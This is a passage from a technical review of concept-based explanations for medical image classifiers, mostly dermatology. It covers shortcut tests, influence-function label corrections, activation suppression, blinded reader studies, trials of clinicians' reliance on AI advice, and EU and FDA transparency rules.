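| Blinded relabelling | Experts change flagged labels more often than unflagged ones | Similar rates of change in both groups | Similar rates of change in both groups |
| Same test with corrected labels | Score changes clearly | Score changes little | Score changes little |
| Data from clinics that take pictures differently | Depends on what the old labels tracked | Feature loses its link with the disease, and accuracy falls | Feature keeps its link with the disease, and accuracy holds up better |

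These predictions assume that there is only one fault and that the score helped to locate the errors. Random errors spread evenly over the images would give similar rates of change in both groups. If "veil" labels correlate with the presence of rulers and the classifier also uses rulers, the veil's score will fall after relabelling, and the ruler will need a separate test.

Only the last row separates a shortcut from a real sign. Its test data should come from a setting where a change in practice has broken the correlation, such as a clinic that puts a ruler beside every lesion. If the test set were instead selected so that veils were equally common in melanomas and naevi, even a classifier that uses veils properly would do worse.

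### Breaking the correlation

Huang, McKay and Durr (*DDxBasis*, 2026) tried this last step with a shortcut they had planted. Their skin classifier splits its evidence for each diagnosis into contributions from six learned axes, each contrasting two groups of diagnoses. The team drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in the training set and on 5% of the other images. In the test set, they drew it on images of the other diagnoses instead of on melanomas.

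Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis, fell by 25.1 points to 58.1%. The dots did not affect a classifier trained without them. One axis accounted for 83% of the dot's evidence for melanoma, and removing it raised accuracy on the reversed images to 78.0%. Removing the best alternative axis lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average, so removing just any axis would not have helped. The classifier trained without dots scored about 85%, which suggests that removing the axis restored most, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

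Huang and colleagues also tested suspected shortcuts that they had not planted. They flagged five axes, across several kinds of medical image, that were most strongly linked to how an image was taken or its context. One tracked the view of a chest X-ray. The AUC was 0.88 on X-rays whose view matched the diagnosis it usually accompanies, but 0.66 on the rest. Part of that gap could arise because bedside X-rays come from sicker patients and may be harder to read. The classifiers did not rely on the other flagged axes, which included the rotation of the film and the crowding of cells in bone-marrow images, so correcting every flagged axis would have removed harmless information. The team leaves the repair of the X-ray view shortcut to future work.

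### Estimating the effect of corrected labels

Full retraining can take hours. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate its result with an influence function, which calculates how far a trained model's weights would move if some of its training labels changed. For the part of the model that predicts concepts, the estimate is:

new weights = old weights − H⁻¹ · Σ (gradient with corrected label − gradient with old label)

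The sum covers the corrected labels. A gradient describes how strongly and in which direction one label pushes the weights. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the training error curves around the current weights, and therefore how strongly the whole dataset keeps them from changing.

An invented model has a single weight, w, which it uses as the veil value for every image. Its error for an image is half the squared difference between w and the label. Four of its ten training images have the label "veil present", so the best weight is 0.4. A dermatologist then changes one label from absent (0) to present (1). The gradient for that label changes from 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 to 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, a difference of −1. H is 10 because each image contributes 1. Dividing the difference by H and subtracting the result from the old weight gives 0.4 + 1/10 = 0.5, exactly what retraining would give.

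In a neural network, the curvature changes with the weights, so the result is only approximate. Lin and colleagues also need a second calculation of the same kind, because the step that predicts the diagnosis was trained on the old concept predictions.

Researchers changed one concept label in a random 3% of images and compared the updated model with a retrained one. On knee X-rays, updating took 2.36 minutes and retraining took 297.77. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.8808 after the update and 0.8825 after retraining. On Derm7pt, the scores were 0.7813 and 0.7826.

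The close agreement on Derm7pt is weaker evidence than it looks. The test involved one label in each of 3% of the images, or about 0.4% of the labels for the seven structures, so a model without the update might have scored much the same. A test on bird photographs is more informative because the team flipped 10% of the concept labels. After the repair, the updated model's F1 score was within 0.003 of the retrained model's.

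In all these tests the errors were random and the team knew where they were. The method repairs errors that someone has already found. Finding them is harder, and is the job of the automatic detectors discussed earlier. Two models can also have the same F1 score but weight a concept differently, so it is safer to use the quick estimate to decide whether more relabelling is worthwhile and a fully retrained model for the final test.

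An influence function estimates how a classifier would change if its training data changed, whereas the concept influence score describes a fixed classifier. Lin and colleagues also use influence functions to rank concepts by how much worse the model would perform if it had never learned them. A concept could rank low on this measure because other concepts can replace it, but still have a large concept influence score in the current model.

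### Teaching a classifier to ignore a shortcut

If the fault is a shortcut, developers can collect better data, try to change how the classifier uses the feature, or add edited images to the training set, as Xing and colleagues did with chest X-rays.

An early attempt in dermatology dates from 2023. Yan, Yu and colleagues, in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model’s Decision*, grouped maps of the image regions a network responded to, and a person named the groups that showed artefacts. The team learned CAVs for five artefacts and 12 clinical concepts, and replaced the network's last layer with one that used only the resulting concept scores. A user could then write a rule such as "never use dark corners". During further training, the program penalised the new layer whenever a change in the forbidden score would have changed its output:

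penalty = λ · Σ (∂output / ∂forbidden concept score)²

The method was tested on 3,576 dermoscopic images selected from the ISIC collections and divided into five sets. In each training set, every image of one class showed the same artefact, but that link did not hold in the test set. The table gives accuracy over both classes, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

| Artefact and the class that showed it in training | Original network | After rewriting |
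|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9% ± 0.8 | 83.2% ± 2.5 |
| Hairs, benign | 64.3% ± 2.1 | 74.9% ± 1.5 |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1% ± 2.1 | 75.9% ± 1.4 |
| Rulers, benign | 77.9% ± 6.3 | 80.4% ± 6.8 |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6% ± 0.7 | 62.2% ± 0.6 |

The improvement for dark corners is large, but the improvement for rulers is well within the variation between runs. Yan and colleagues suggest that accuracy on images with air pockets improved little because air pockets are not an important artefact. The original network's accuracy on these images was 60.6%, as low as on images with dark corners, which makes this explanation doubtful. The CAV may have failed to capture air pockets, or those test images may have been difficult for other reasons.

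They also tried to make DeepDerm ignore dark skin, and tested it on Diverse Dermatology Images. The AUC for the darkest skin tones rose from 0.579 to 0.600, about the size of the variation between runs. The classifier remained nearly as poor for these patients, perhaps because its training set contained relatively few images of dark skin.

### Suppressing a direction, and its cost

Retraining isn't always possible, so some methods change the activations of a finished network instead. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, in *Reactive Model Correction*, studied one called P-ClArC. It represents an artefact by a CAV, v, of length 1, and corrects an image's activations a as follows:

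corrected activations = a − v · (v · (a − average activations of images without the artefact))

This sets the image's position along v to the average for artefact-free images and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. If that average is 1, an image with a bright reflection at position 5 moves to 1. An artefact-free image at position 3 also moves to 1 and loses whatever information had placed it at 3.

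The method therefore assumes that artefact-free images hardly vary along v. But in a network trained on ISIC 2019, Bareeva and colleagues found that images with pale skin or white patches scored high on the direction for reflections, although they contained no reflection. White patches can matter for a diagnosis, so the correction could remove real evidence along with the shortcut.

The team suppressed plasters, skin markings and reflections, three artefacts that accompany benign diagnoses in these images. (In the experiment by Winkler and colleagues, ink raised the melanoma score, so the direction of a shortcut depends on the dataset.) They then tried applying the correction only under certain conditions, such as when the network had predicted a diagnosis linked to the artefact or when a separate detector had found the artefact in the image. The table shows accuracy on images without artefacts.

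| Network | No correction | Always correct | Linked diagnosis | Artefact detected | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |

Correcting every image cut ResNet18's F1 score from 79.4 to 21.5. F1 fell more steeply than accuracy, which suggests that the model mostly stopped recognising the rarer diagnoses. The conditions prevented most of this loss by leaving most artefact-free images uncorrected.

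It is less clear whether the corrections also removed the shortcut. In ResNet18, an attribution method traced 9.1% of the prediction to the artefact's area before correction and between 8.3% and 8.6% after. Correcting every image lowered this share only to 8.2%, so the model still seems to rely heavily on the artefact after one direction per artefact is suppressed.

A correction applied only when a detector finds the artefact also fails when the detector misses it. Pasting a reflection onto every test image reduced VGG16's accuracy to 20.1%. Constant correction raised it to 56.8%, but detector-based correction raised it only to 27.6%. ResNet18's accuracy was slightly lower with detector-based correction (46.2%) than with no correction (50.1%).

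### Correcting concepts for one patient

Lin and colleagues point out that when a doctor corrects a concept value in a bottleneck model, the underlying fault remains, so the model may repeat the mistake with the next patient.

In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) measured the most such corrections might achieve in three cancer-imaging tasks. Their models had learned from concept annotations for only 10% of the training patients. A program compared each predicted concept with the recorded label, replaced every wrong prediction, and recomputed the diagnosis without changing the last layer.

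| Task | AUC with predicted concepts | AUC after correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.825 | 0.836 | +0.011 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.767 | 0.801 | +0.034 |
| Lung nodules | 0.764 | 0.903 | +0.139 |

This is an oracle test, because the program corrected only concepts already known to be wrong. A doctor would also have to check the correct values, and would sometimes replace one with a wrong value. In the robot benchmark described earlier, a simulated expert's imperfect corrections achieved less than half of the possible gain.

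The lung-nodule result is also limited because the "malignant" label came from radiologists' ratings of how malignant each nodule looked, not from biopsies. Six of the seven concepts came from radiologists' ratings too, and a radiologist who notes a spiky edge will tend to rate the nodule as suspicious. Supplying those concepts may therefore have helped the model predict the radiologists' opinion more than detect cancer.

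Huang and colleagues used an even more generous oracle, which required knowing the true diagnosis for each skin image. They replaced the evidence on the most misleading axis with the average for that diagnosis, and balanced accuracy rose from 82.3% to 94.8%.

### When a less harmful correction helps less

Even an accurate correction to one concept can make a diagnosis worse, particularly if the doctor leaves other wrong concepts uncorrected. Some developers therefore train models to reduce this harm. Lai and colleagues examined whether this training improves diagnoses after correction.

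They measured the loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the right diagnosis. Harm is the average increase in loss over all corrections, counting those that helped as zero. Gain is the average decrease, counting those that hurt as zero. So:

loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − gain

Suppose four corrections change a model's loss by +0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and 0. Its harm is 0.05 and its gain 0.25, so the loss falls by 0.20 on average. In a second model, every change is half as large. Its harm is lower, at 0.025, but its loss falls by only 0.10 on average.

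A high initial loss can also make harm look low. If a partial correction leaves two models with a loss of 0.60, the harm is 0.05 for the one that started at 0.55 and zero for the one that started at 0.62, although the second model's corrected diagnosis is no better.

The main experiment used 336 models, trained on every combination of three breast-ultrasound collections. The team trained half the models to reduce the average loss over the possible corrections and half to reduce the worst loss. Both kinds had the same starting prediction, so only their responses to corrections differed. In all 21 comparisons, worst-case training reduced harm but reduced gain by more. For models trained and tested on the BUS-BRA collection, harm fell by 0.039 and gain by 0.073. The loss after correction was therefore 0.034 higher, which lowers the typical probability of the right diagnosis by about 3%.

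A developer could easily have chosen the less helpful model. On BUS-BRA, worst-case training also gave a slightly higher AUC before any correction, 0.728 against 0.714. When Lai and colleagues chose between models by harm alone, with two features corrected per patient, correction fixed fewer wrong diagnoses in the chosen model on all three collections, by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points.

The cause was clearer in tests on bird photographs. A training penalty on harm reduced harm for all 80 sets of concepts and barely changed accuracy. But the loss also rose for all 80, and almost all of the increase was already present before any correction, so the penalty had mainly given the model a worse starting point. Multiplying the responses of a model trained without the penalty by about 0.13 reduced the largest harm by as much as the penalty did, with a lower loss.

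The result held in 21 out of 21 clinical comparisons, but these share images and models, so the evidence is narrower than 21 independent comparisons would provide. The models also predicted concepts badly. For every BUS-BRA feature, always guessing the most common answer would have been more accurate. The two kinds of training did not differ clearly for patients where the reference model got most features right. The BUS-BRA result reversed with one type of last layer when responses were rescaled to cause equal harm and models from both kinds of training started from the worst-case model's prediction. On a reserved set of 146 patients, the loss was 0.008 higher with worst-case training, but the 95% interval ran from −0.001 to +0.021.

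When a tester repeats an influence test after a repair, the ruler's score could be lower only because the classifier has become less responsive overall, though Lai and colleagues did not study this. Suppose the ruler's score falls from 1.2 to 0.3 and the veil's falls from 1.6 to 0.4. The classifier is now four times less responsive to both, but it relies on the ruler as much as before relative to the veil. The tester should therefore compare the scores of several concepts before and after the repair, along with accuracy on images where the ruler no longer accompanies the diagnosis.

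## What should clinicians require before they trust a score?

Someone who shows a clinician an influence score may be claiming any of three things:

- The score describes the classifier correctly. For example, adding a blue-whitish veil really does raise this classifier's melanoma logit by 1.2.
- The classifier's reasoning is clinically sound. A veil is evidence of melanoma, and the classifier gives it a sensible weight.
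- Doctors who see the score make better decisions.

Clinicians need separate evidence for the score's accuracy, the classifier's soundness, and its effect on doctors' decisions. A score of 1.2 for a ruler may accurately describe a classifier that nobody should use, and a sound classifier with an accurate score may still lead doctors to accept its mistakes. *ReCAP* (2026), which describes a method that checks concepts one at a time before diagnosing, reports that the explanation can be unreliable even when the diagnosis is right, and recommends evaluating the two separately.

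### Evidence about the score and the classifier

The table lists what a clinician can request before accepting that a score is accurate or that the reasoning behind it is sound.

| Item | Bears on | Evidence to request | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | Accuracy of the score | A written definition of the concept, the number of independent readers, and their agreement on images like the clinic's own | One reader, or a model's labels that no expert has checked |
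| Edit specificity | Accuracy of the score | How often the edit worked, and how much it changed the other concepts and the colour | Another concept changed about as much as the target |
| Known-answer and null tests | Accuracy of the score | Results for a classifier trained on this very concept, and for classifiers trained on shuffled labels | The score is no larger than those from shuffled labels |
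| Retraining | Accuracy of the score | Scores after rebuilding the testing tool, and after retraining the classifier | The sign or the ranking of concepts changes |
| Other sites | Both | Scores and diagnostic accuracy at clinics that take pictures differently | Accuracy falls where a suspected shortcut is missing |
| Skin tone | Both | Label rates within each disease, edit success, scores and sensitivity for each group, with patient numbers | Only an overall average |
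| Blinded expert reading | Both | Dermatologists' descriptions of what changed in the edited images | Readers see a different change from the one in the score's name |

Good results in one row can't make up for a gap in another. For example, Rahman and colleagues' melanoma audit has strong known-answer tests, but no dermatologist examined its generated images.

A researcher who wants to know whether a training method tends to create shortcuts needs several training runs, but a hospital uses one fixed network. That network's score can be accurate even if a retrained copy would score differently. The hospital does need new scores each time the vendor updates the product.

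An overall average can hide a failure in a small group. If a veil adds 1.5 logits in 90 patients with light skin and 0.1 in 10 patients with dark skin, the average is still 1.36.

When clinicians suspect a shortcut, the AUC on edited images is also worth requesting. Changing only the view of a chest X-ray doesn't change the diagnosis, so a sound classifier should rank the edited images about as well as the originals. When Xing and colleagues planted a link between view and diagnosis, the AUC fell towards chance on the edited images as the link grew stronger, but declined more gradually on the originals.

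A classifier should also give each sign a sensible weight, which clinicians can check on the logit scale. Suppose that among a clinic's own patients, a veil triples the odds of melanoma after accounting for the other signs. That corresponds to a logit increase of ln 3, or about 1.1. A classifier that adds 3 logits for a veil multiplies the odds by about 20, so it relies far too heavily on a real sign. The comparison is rough because the clinic's estimate depends on its own concept labels and on which other signs it accounts for.

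### A blinded reading of edited images

Experts have rated edited medical images before, but mainly for realism. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026) replaced breast lesions in mammograms with healthy-looking tissue. A radiologist with more than 35 years' experience then rated 70 edited and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were real. The real images often scored only 2 or 3 out of 5 for realism, and the edited ones scored slightly lower. The radiologist noted faults in the source images, such as low contrast and missing breast tissue. Without the real mammograms for comparison, the low ratings would have looked like a failure of the generator.

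That test had only one reader, so it could not measure agreement between readers. Six radiologists later rated another 100 edited images, with two or three readers per image, but this time without real images for comparison. Images with larger edited areas tended to get lower ratings.

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, asked ophthalmologists and AI researchers to pick the odd one out from sets of retinal images. The participants could not tell edited photographs from real ones, but they identified edited OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina) more often than chance. A realistic edit can still show the wrong change, such as a darker lesion instead of a veil.

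A reading study for an influence score should therefore ask readers what changed. A design for the blue-whitish veil could look like this:

- Readers: five dermatologists from at least two centres who use dermoscopy regularly and had no part in labelling the images or building the classifier.
- Edited pairs: 100 photographs that the generator and classifier did not see in training. Each pair shows the photograph regenerated without a change beside a version with a veil added, so any blur from regeneration affects both.
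- Control pairs: 50 other photographs, each regenerated twice without changing a concept. The organisers mark one version at random as "edited".
- Real photographs: 40 single images, half of them labelled as showing a veil.
- Repeats: 20 of the pairs again at the end, to measure each reader's consistency.

Each reader sees the pairs in a different random order, with the two images in each pair randomly assigned to left and right. The readers don't know the diagnosis, the labels, the classifier's output or which concept the study is about. For each pair, they first describe any difference in their own words. Then, for colour and each of the seven checklist structures, they say whether the left image shows more, the right shows more, the two are equal, or they can't tell. Finally, they say which lesion looks more suspicious. For the single photographs, they record which structures are present.

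The study should report the raw percentage agreement and Gwet's AC for each structure. It should use Gwet's AC instead of kappa because "equal" will be by far the most common answer.

The main result compares edited and control pairs:

net recognition = share of edited pairs in which most readers see more veil in the edited version − the same share for control pairs

Suppose most readers see more veil in 70 of the 100 edited pairs and in 5 of the 50 control pairs (10%). Net recognition is then 60 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 48 to 72. Suppose they also see a darker lesion in 55% of edited pairs and 10% of control pairs, a net 45 points. The edit then darkened lesions three quarters as often as it added a veil, so the "veil" score measures the classifier's response to both changes.

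The organisers should decide before the reading which results would count against the score. Nobody has established standard limits, but two reasonable ones would be a net recognition below 50 points, or a net change in any other feature more than half as large as the change in the veil. The invented result passes the first limit and fails the second. The same limits should apply to the results for patients with dark skin, so the reading needs to include enough of them. With only 20 pairs from these patients, a recognition rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

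The single photographs help show whether the labels or the generator is at fault. If readers rarely see a veil in real images labelled "veil", the labels are suspect. If they agree with the labels on real images but don't see a veil in the edited ones, the generator has probably failed. If they disagree with each other on both real and edited images, the study can't settle the question, and a score named after that concept will mean different things to different doctors.

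The organisers can also recalculate the influence score using only the pairs in which readers saw no change except the veil. If the score falls from 1.2 to 0.2, most of the original score probably came from side effects. They should first check that the veils in those pairs are as clear as in the other pairs, because a fainter veil would also lower the score.

### Do explanations improve doctors' decisions?

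No published trial seems to have shown doctors counterfactual influence scores and measured the effect on their diagnoses. Kelly and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether clinicians find their edited images useful for auditing. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* uses edited images for teaching. The closest evidence comes from studies that told people which concepts a model had detected.

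Such studies should measure more than accuracy. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as abandoning a correct decision because of wrong advice, and correct self-reliance as keeping that decision despite the advice. When the person is wrong and the advice is right, changing the decision is correct reliance and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance. Measuring these outcomes requires recording the person's decision before showing the advice. If the initial decision and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice.

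According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reported a three-phase study of 116 clinicians in 2024. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2% unaided and 72.3% when they saw the AI's diagnosis. It was 73.2% when the image was also marked with the melanoma or naevus features the AI had detected, a difference well within chance. Yet with these explanations, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%. Their agreement with the AI's wrong diagnoses rose from 63% to 67.9%, but the interval for that change ran from −1.2 to +10.9 points, so the true effect could be a small benefit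 or a substantial harm.

The clinicians' trust in the AI was also nearly the same whether its reported confidence was high (6.95 out of 10) or low (6.96).

Annotators' labels can affect how clinicians respond to an AI's explanations. The AI's most common explanation for a naevus was "melanoma simulator", a harmless lesion that looks like melanoma, because one annotator had chosen that label for most of the naevi. Many clinicians disagreed with this explanation. For melanomas, clinicians trusted the AI somewhat more when its explanation overlapped with their own, but this was not the case for naevi.

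In a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 dermoscopic images with the AI's diagnosis alone, and then the same images with explanations as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which is about half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist over 16 images. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

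The new system showed only its most confident explanation, which may have made it clearer than the earlier system. But the phase with explanations always came second, so practice or a second look at the same images could account for some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues think memory played little part, citing evidence that doctors recognise few medical images they have seen before. They also tracked the dermatologists' eyes and found more fixations when explanations were shown, even when the dermatologist agreed with the AI (16.7 against 14.2 per image). The dermatologists may have been paying closer attention, or there may just have been more on the screen to look at.

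Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let 12 dermatology clinicians edit the concepts in a bottleneck model trained on SkinCon. Each diagnosed ten images, on which the model was right 70% of the time. They agreed with the model's initial diagnosis on 81.8% of the images where they edited nothing and 65.6% of those where they edited concepts. Furby and colleagues conclude that clinicians who made no edits over-trusted the model. But clinicians may have edited mainly when they already disagreed with the diagnosis, which would also explain the difference in agreement. Accuracy was almost the same with and without edits, at 78.6% and 78.0%.

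Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, point out that the clinicians' study had no group without AI and no group that saw only the diagnosis. Their own experiments included both kinds of group, but they tested 705 lay people on fraudulent emails and two species of sparrow. The AI was right on eight of the ten items that each person saw.

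| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| AI's answer | 81% | 79% |
| AI's answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| AI's answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Showing concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy over showing the answer alone in either task. But when the AI misclassified an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that explanations can help people catch errors, although the difference was barely significant (P = 0.047) and each person saw only two wrong answers.

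About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Among those who did, accuracy in the sparrow task was 86%, significantly higher than with the answer alone. More motivated people may have been more likely to edit, but leaving out the non-editors made no difference in the email task. Bogani and colleagues suggest that explanations help most when people find the task difficult and the concepts easy to recognise. Melanoma diagnosis is difficult, but even experts find many of its concepts hard to recognise.

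Higher accuracy doesn't show that people have become better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Between the first and fourth displays tested, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. They had simply become more likely to agree. If every rejection of wrong advice leads to the right answer, overall accuracy is:

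- first display: 0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% = 61.8%;
- fourth display: 0.75 × 77.4% + 0.25 × 35.4% = 66.9%.

Accuracy rises by five points because the AI is usually right. If the AI were right for only 40% of a group of patients, the same behaviour by doctors would lower accuracy in that group from 53.4% to 52.2%. An explanation that makes doctors more willing to agree with the AI could therefore help most patients but harm those for whom the classifier relies on a misleading shortcut.

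A radiology study had a more favourable result. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with AI predictions alone and 83.8% when explanations were added. The disease detection rate was 90.4% in both groups, so the benefit seems to have come from fewer false alarms.

Across medicine, explanations have had mixed effects on performance. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counted 13 studies that measured this effect: five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* reviewed seven imaging studies, four of which reported higher trust. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM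 staging with PET-CT* found that explanations made ten radiologists more willing to adopt an AI for staging lung cancer. Greater trust and willingness to adopt an AI are not evidence of better decisions, especially if they rise equally for right and wrong advice.

To show that an influence score helps, a trial should randomly assign doctors to work unaided, with the classifier's output, or with both the output and the score. The doctors should give a diagnosis before seeing any advice. The cases should include enough wrong outputs to measure over-reliance, including some caused by a known shortcut. The trial should report results for wrong advice separately.

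### Is validated performance enough?

Some researchers would rather focus on validation than on explanations. The 2024 dermatology study cites Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that thorough internal and external validation can address doubts about reliability without the problems that explanations introduce. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent and relied on it too much. It recommends making users check the AI's advice, for instance by asking them why it might be wrong.

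The argument for explanations is that a doctor is responsible for the diagnosis and can't judge advice without knowing its basis. The 2024 study also criticizes maps that only highlight part of an image, because if the highlighted area contains both a real sign of disease and a ruler, the doctor can't tell which one the classifier used. Naming the concept is supposed to remove this doubt, provided the name is right. The scoping review found some evidence that explanations expose errors, in studies where clinicians trusted an AI less after it explained incorrect advice.

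Validation also has limits. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* tested a classifier at several centres, where it performed better than dermatologists. This is much stronger evidence of diagnostic performance than any influence score could provide. But all the centres were in Germany, the study included few patients with the darkest skin types, and it did not measure whether the classifier changed doctors' management decisions. Good accuracy also can't reveal a shortcut that is present in both the training and test images.

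Clinicians should require validated performance first. An influence score is more useful for finding out why a classifier might fail elsewhere, so it helps people who audit classifiers more than a doctor with one patient. A hospital can use an average score for rulers to decide whether to reject a product or change how it takes photographs, but a doctor can't use that average to determine whether a particular patient's diagnosis is wrong.

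### What regulators require

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A diagnosis that a dermatologist makes with a classifier's help is usually not a solely automated decision. Papers on explainable AI sometimes overstate the law. The 2024 dermatology study, for example, says that the regulation requires all algorithm-based decisions to be interpretable by their users.

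The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets broader duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Providers must make a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, state its accuracy and known limits, and design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The EU has since postponed these duties.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published transparency principles with the Canadian and British regulators in 2024. The principles cover a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also recommended reporting performance for subgroups of patients.

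These texts call for information about performance and limits, but none requires a counterfactual concept test or sets a pass mark for an explanation. A manufacturer can meet them without producing most of the evidence in the checklist, so hospitals that want that evidence will usually have to make it a condition of purchase.
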